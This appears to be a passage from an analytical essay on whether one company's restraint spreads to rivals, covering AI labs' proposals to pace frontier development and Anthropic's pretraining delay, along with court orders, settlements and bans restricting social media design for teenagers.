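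On 30 November, according to The Next Web, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Such an agreement needs a measure that companies can check, just as pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on firms seeing what their rivals can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

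Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could stay within a limit on text prediction while making its model far better at mathematics or hacking. The objection is serious because an agreement on the wrong measure might redirect the race without slowing it. Still, within a week, two of the leading competitors had moved from general appeals to discussing how to define a limit.

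### A six-week delay

Anthropic also took some steps alone. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

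Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects attempted misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, on top of the dozens who had already moved. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Existing products stayed on sale throughout.

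Anthropic's clauses on competitors did not clearly require any of this. The company had written in February that it could not commit to unilateral restraint, but in November it restrained itself to some extent. A company may therefore do more than its written policy commits it to, as well as less.

It is harder to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of China, six weeks would use up about half of the first lead and less than a quarter of the second. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the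 company's shares jumped on the news. A share price reacts to many things at once, but a jump is at least not what one would expect if investors thought that a short pause would ruin a leading developer.

Others thought the steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After seeing the details, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. They might delay progress by less than that, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic calls the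 wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

### Whether rivals would follow a leader

Amodei's case for leading by example rests on what he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

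The history of the scaling policy gives this some support. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require leading developers to publish theirs. The fifth premise of the replacement argument, that rivals will not follow, was false in this case. But writing a framework requires far less sacrifice than holding back a model, and both rivals' frameworks made allowances for competitors who did not join in. Their example shows that companies will copy each other's safety documents, but it is much weaker evidence that they would copy a pause that required a large sacrifice.

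A pause might also put pressure on governments. Anthropic has said that under its old policy, uncertain test results gave it only a weak case for asking others to act. A company that gives up revenue to pause offers lawmakers a different kind of evidence, because it has less reason to exaggerate the danger. Anthropic tried to use its delay this way, announcing it in the essay in which Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The embedded evaluators are a more encouraging precedent. Anthropic committed to them in September, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry, though it is unclear how much of that was due to Anthropic's example.

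Amodei opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful developers can make it safe. If Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be made safe, he writes, "we would stop". He also argues that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead. On this view, a company that paused for long would lose the lead to less careful firms or to China, and with it the influence that made its example worth setting.

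This argument is weakest on how much influence depends on being ahead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead, Anthropic drives its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If Anthropic's idea of good safety is still inadequate, he argues, the harm from the first race outweighs the benefit from the second. An assessment of Anthropic's influence should include how much its rivals sped up to keep up with it, as well as the practices they copied.

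The claim that a paused company would lose its ability to do safety research is also too strong, at least for short pauses. If current models are a gold mine for alignment, as Amodei says, a company that stopped training new ones would still have plenty to study. It would gradually lose access to the most advanced systems as other developers moved ahead, and it might lose the revenue that pays for the research. Both are good reasons to worry about a pause of several years, but they matter little for one of several months.

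Amodei also accepts, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He favours tighter controls on chip exports, which would lengthen that lead and allow a longer slowdown. A halt of a year or more could erase the lead, unless Chinese developers were advancing largely by copying American ones, in which case they would slow down too. Neither side of the debate has settled whether they are copying to that extent.

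The executives' statements also don't establish whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because all of the executives have something to gain. Anthropic benefits if the public believes that a careful company has to stay at the front, and if Congress makes its rivals slow down with it. OpenAI benefits from a limit measured in a way it chose. A company also gives up nothing by calling for everyone to slow down, so it would do so as readily in a prisoner's dilemma as in a stag hunt.

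Rivals' actions during Anthropic's delay will be better evidence. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the day that Anthropic announced the delay, too soon to be a response. Google DeepMind had credited AI's self-improvement for its latest model's progress only a day earlier. If either company postpones one of its own training runs before Anthropic resumes in January, that would be the first sacrifice to suggest that a leading AI developer's pause can spread. If neither does, it will show only that a six-week delay was not enough to get them to do so.

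## Redesigns and bans imposed by courts and governments

A company under a court order no longer has to decide whether restraint is worthwhile. But an order against one company doesn't stop its users from switching to a competitor. A rule that binds every rival is more effective, because users can then switch only to services the rule doesn't cover.

Goodman and colleagues' payment experiment gives a rough idea of the difference. When people spent less time on Instagram, 45% of that time went to Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, 26% to other phone apps and the rest to activities off the phone. If a rule closed all five social apps and the lost time was divided among the remaining alternatives in the same proportions, about 47% would go to other phone apps and 53% to activities off the phone. Assuming again that the other apps do half as much harm per hour, closing all five would remove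 76% of the harm of the lost hours, compared with 42% for closing Instagram alone. However, the participants were paid to cut down, while most of the rules so far apply to teenagers who may not want to stop.

### One company in one state

In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram had substantially contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment, in addition to the $375 million in civil penalties that a jury had set in March. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid cut it to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared the blame.

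He also ordered changes to the apps for users under 18. Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and keep its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with them. The time limit averages three hours a day, so it would restrict the heaviest users but not a teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps. According to Meta's internal data, the top 1% in New Mexico by time spent on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month. A teenager at that level would have to cut about 55 hours a month.

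The order covers only New Mexico, where about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month in early 2024. Meta's duties last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. PBS News reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing the new features and planned to appeal. Nobody can measure the order's effect on teenagers until Meta makes the changes.

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

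Biedscheid granted none of the state's requests about Meta's recommendation algorithm, although he thought it did harm. He found that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement in ways that hurt teenagers, and that recommendations could draw them into harmful feedback loops. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had testified that Meta could instead optimise for educational or well-being goals, ask users more often what they valued, and measure that value over longer periods.

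The judge gave three reasons for refusing. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational", with no objective standard that Meta could meet. They would interfere too much with Meta's business. And because they would change how posts appear, they would probably violate both the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

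A more precise request might have overcome the first reason, but Biedscheid also objected to restricting autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations on Meta's platforms alone. The whole industry uses these features, and Meta's competitors were not part of the case, so he reasoned that the restrictions could threaten Meta's viability. Similarly, he expected that strict age checks would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms".

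The judge thus accepted a version of the replacement argument, which combines two claims. The first is that an order might be unfair to Meta, which would lose business to companies that behave no better. This could be true even if the order greatly reduced harm. The second is that the order would not work because users would merely shift to competitors. Biedscheid cited no estimate of how many would move, and he did not explain why his own 90-hour limit would not send teenagers to the same competitors. One possible reason is that the limit affects only heavy users, whereas a difficult age check could turn away anyone who wants to join.

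### A settlement that depends on three rivals

Meta made a much wider agreement 20 days later. Its trial against several states had begun in California on 18 August, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and a federal judge entered a settlement on 26 August. California counted 51 attorneys general in the agreement, while Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives the number as 52. Texas reached a separate agreement, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

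PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, worked out the deadlines and payments from the settlement documents. Meta will pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.2 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. The table lists the main design changes, with PPC Land's general six-month deadline for product changes where it gives no separate date.

| Change for teenagers | Main terms | Due |
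|---|---|---|
| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, plus a notice after every 15 minutes without a break | Late December 2026 |
| Chronological feed | Teenagers can make it their default, and Meta must offer it every 90 days | Late December 2026 |
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps, excluding messages and videos of at least 22 minutes | Late February 2027 |
| Night block | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages and settings | Late February 2027 |
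| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Late February 2027 |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Late February 2027 |
| Beauty filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery | Late February 2027 |
| Autoplay | An easily found way to turn it off, which parents can enforce | Late February 2027 |
| Age checks | Applied to every user in the participating states | Late August 2027 |

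Teenagers need a supervising parent's approval to loosen the daily limit or show like counts. Meta must also improve its detection of children under 13. Better reporting tools are due in February 2027, and an age-prediction model must cover all accounts by August 2028. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance.

New Mexico's attorney general called this settlement weaker than his state's order, according to Fortune (2026). The settlement is stricter on screen time, since two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, but a parent can relax that limit, and a teenager who reaches it can still watch long videos. The settlement also does slightly more about the feed. The ranked feed remains the default, but Meta must repeatedly offer teenagers the chronological one without steering them towards either choice. Teenagers have rarely chosen calmer settings that they had to look for,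 and these prompts will test whether they didn't want those settings or just didn't find them.

None of the product changes in the settlement was due by early December 2026, so it is too early to know how much less time teenagers would spend on the products or where they would spend that time instead.

Several of its terms depend on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits and age checks. If all three do, Meta's limit tightens to one hour per app, still with a two-hour total, and the night block grows from six hours to nine. Platformer reports that the time restrictions would also last ten years instead of five. The rivals could accept the limits in a settlement, adopt them voluntarily with an outside audit, or come under a law that requires them.

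Meta owes about $5 billion of its payments only if the same condition is met and rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owe the states comparable sums. Meta therefore pays more if its competitors join, which could mean that it values equal restrictions very highly or that it doubted these conditions would ever be met. If it put the chance at one in five, for example, the promise had an expected cost of only $1 billion.

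Meta (2026) wrote in an open letter to TikTok and YouTube that "we cannot do it alone". In its announcement of the settlement, Meta argued that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". If so, the restrictions should reduce the time teenagers spend on Meta's apps but have little effect on their total screen time. Meta will have data on the use of its own apps, but outside researchers would need to follow teenagers across several apps to test the effect on total screen time.

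A competitor has a reason to hold out, since it could keep its design and pick up teenagers who had reached Meta's limit. A single holdout would prevent the second stage from starting. The extra $5 billion gives the states a reason to sue that competitor. In game-theory terms, the states could impose the penalty needed to secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Connecticut's attorney general told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat "You're next", according to Fortune (2026). *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying states a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. Platformer objected that Congress, not a "social media cartel", should decide such matters.

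Swift (2026) reported that none of the three rivals had said by 28 August whether it would make similar changes. In September, Loynds (2026) wrote in *9 Changes Meta Has To Make To Facebook And Instagram* that TikTok had rejected Meta's call. Yet about a month after Meta's deal, TikTok settled with Alabama on similar terms, some of them in identical language, according to Keller. Alabama will receive $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. This is some evidence that one company's restrictions can spread to a competitor, though in this case they spread through a single state's lawsuit after TikTok had refused Meta's request.

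### General rules enforced one company at a time

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets common duties for the largest platforms, but the European Commission investigates each one separately. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It thought TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender system. TikTok disputed the findings. On 10 July, the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Meta, naming infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, according to PPC Land. In April, it had accused Meta of failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

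Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that a company can respond, but they do not require a redesign. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta and TikTok could then face the same duties at different times, and whichever had to change first would have some of the disadvantages of acting alone.

TikTok Lite shows how quickly the same law can work against a new feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened a case on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one.

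This was an actual withdrawal, completed within months, but it gives little guidance for the addictive-design cases. The programme had run for only a few weeks in two countries, so few people depended on it, and TikTok kept its main app and recommendation algorithm. Infinite scroll and personalised ranking, by contrast, have been part of TikTok and Instagram for years, and removing them would affect every user and advertiser.

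California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Broadly, platforms need a parent's consent before showing a minor posts that software has chosen using data about that minor. These laws address the recommendation algorithm directly, which the New Mexico judge refused to do, and they cover competing platforms together. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that equivalent state or federal laws can count towards the second stage of Meta's settlement. The feed laws alone would not be enough, because that stage also requires daily time limits and a night block.

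### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia has gone furthest in imposing the same rules on competing platforms. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. According to ChannelNews' *Meta’s $18B Teen Safety Deal Targets TikTok, YouTube & Snapchat*, the rules cover Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, the services whose participation matters most in Meta's settlement.

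The companies fought over which of them the law should cover. The government had first planned to exempt YouTube. In July 2025, YouTube (2025) complained that legal threats from TikTok were influencing the decision, and argued that it was a video service rather than a social network. Days later, the government decided to include YouTube. Companies that oppose a restriction may still want it to cover their competitors, which can help a government close gaps in the law.

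In January 2026, the Australian government announced that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the platforms acted on a large scale. But many children had several accounts, and some may have been inactive. The total does not measure how many children stopped using social media, or how many opened another account with a false age. Children can also watch YouTube without an account, which reduces the platform's control over what they see. To measure evasion, researchers would need to survey children or examine their phone use, since companies can count only the accounts they find.

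Early official evidence on whether users moved to other services was more encouraging. The online safety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in January that downloads of alternative apps had spiked when the ban began but that usage had not. Similarly, after India banned TikTok, downloads of replacements rose much faster than viewing time. If this pattern lasts, a ban covering the main rivals may have a low replacement rate even though new apps are easy to install. However, the Australian evidence covers only one month, during the summer school holidays, and alternatives may become more attractive once enough friends have joined them.

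Australia's ban also resembles the mass deactivation in Bursztyn and colleagues' study, where students wanted less money to give up an app if others were leaving too. Evasion can undo this benefit. If half a class keeps its accounts, the children who obey miss their classmates' conversations, and some will have a strong reason to return. The ban's success depends on how evasion is distributed as well as how common it is, because a few evaders in every class would do less to draw others back than one group of friends who all kept their accounts.

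### Washington's intervention in AI releases

In the summer of 2026, fears about cyberattacks twice led the US government to restrict or delay access to frontier AI models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios called this "improvised regulation". The administration had publicly resisted an approval system for AI like the one for medicines, but officials privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

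Delaying a release affects customers much like a pause, and cutting off access to a model they already use affects them like a withdrawal. Both companies soon returned to the frontier, releasing newer models by November.

It is unclear how many customers switched to competitors in the meantime. OpenAI could have gained when the government acted against Anthropic, but both interventions came within about five weeks, so it had little time to benefit. Google and foreign developers could have gained from both. The interventions show that a government can stop two leading rivals in quick succession, which neither company could do to the other, but not that case-by-case action can slow the whole field.

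Axios reported that the heads of the three companies all favoured more permanent rules, with independent tests before release. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model immediately. Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body with government oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to secure compliance. Altman's proposal deals most directly with rivals abroad, but it would have little leverage over a country that could build comparable models itself.

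### Speech, evasion and the protection of incumbents

American platforms argue that rules about their feeds restrict speech, because choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision. One reply is to regulate how and when a service seeks attention instead of which posts it shows. Biedscheid took this approach by restricting notifications and like counts, which he considered the features least connected with content.

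Other judges have set different limits. In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a broad challenge to California's restrictions on personalised feeds, but blocked the state's rule on like counts as a likely violation of free speech. The two courts thus disagreed about like counts. A settlement mostly avoids this problem because the company agrees to the changes, which may be why Meta's settlement covers so much more than the New Mexico order. But the company can also bargain over which changes to accept.

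Evasion is a serious weakness in any rule for minors, and the Meta settlement includes several defences against it. All accounts that Meta can link to one teenager share a single daily allowance. Users can attempt each type of age check only three times in 24 hours and six times in two years. If Meta has not assessed a user's age within 14 days, it treats that user as a teenager by default.

The checks will still miss some teenagers. If Meta buys a commercial age-checking method, it may wrongly classify as adults up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. These teenagers could escape the restrictions without trying. The rule would still reach at least nine in ten, so these errors are a poor reason to reject it. A better objection is that stricter checks would require more personal information from everyone, including adults. American privacy law already limits what companies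 can collect from children under 13, and Biedscheid cited those limits as another reason for not ordering stronger checks.

Rules for a whole industry can also protect the companies that already dominate it. Axios noted that the largest AI developers have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. One answer is to regulate only the most powerful models, as all three chief executives proposed. But a newcomer that built such a model would still face the full cost of complying just as it began to compete.

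Meta's settlement counts a new social media service as a rival only after four consecutive months with at least five million American teenage users who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. Small companies can therefore grow without the settlement's costs, but teenagers can also use their services to escape its limits. Incumbents have an advantage too, because the first company to settle can shape the terms for everyone else. TikTok's agreement with Alabama already repeats some of the language in Meta's settlement.

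The settlement's definition of a rival also excludes video games and AI chatbots, regardless of how many teenagers use them. Even if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accepted the limits, a teenager who had used up the two hours could still spend the evening talking to a companion chatbot.
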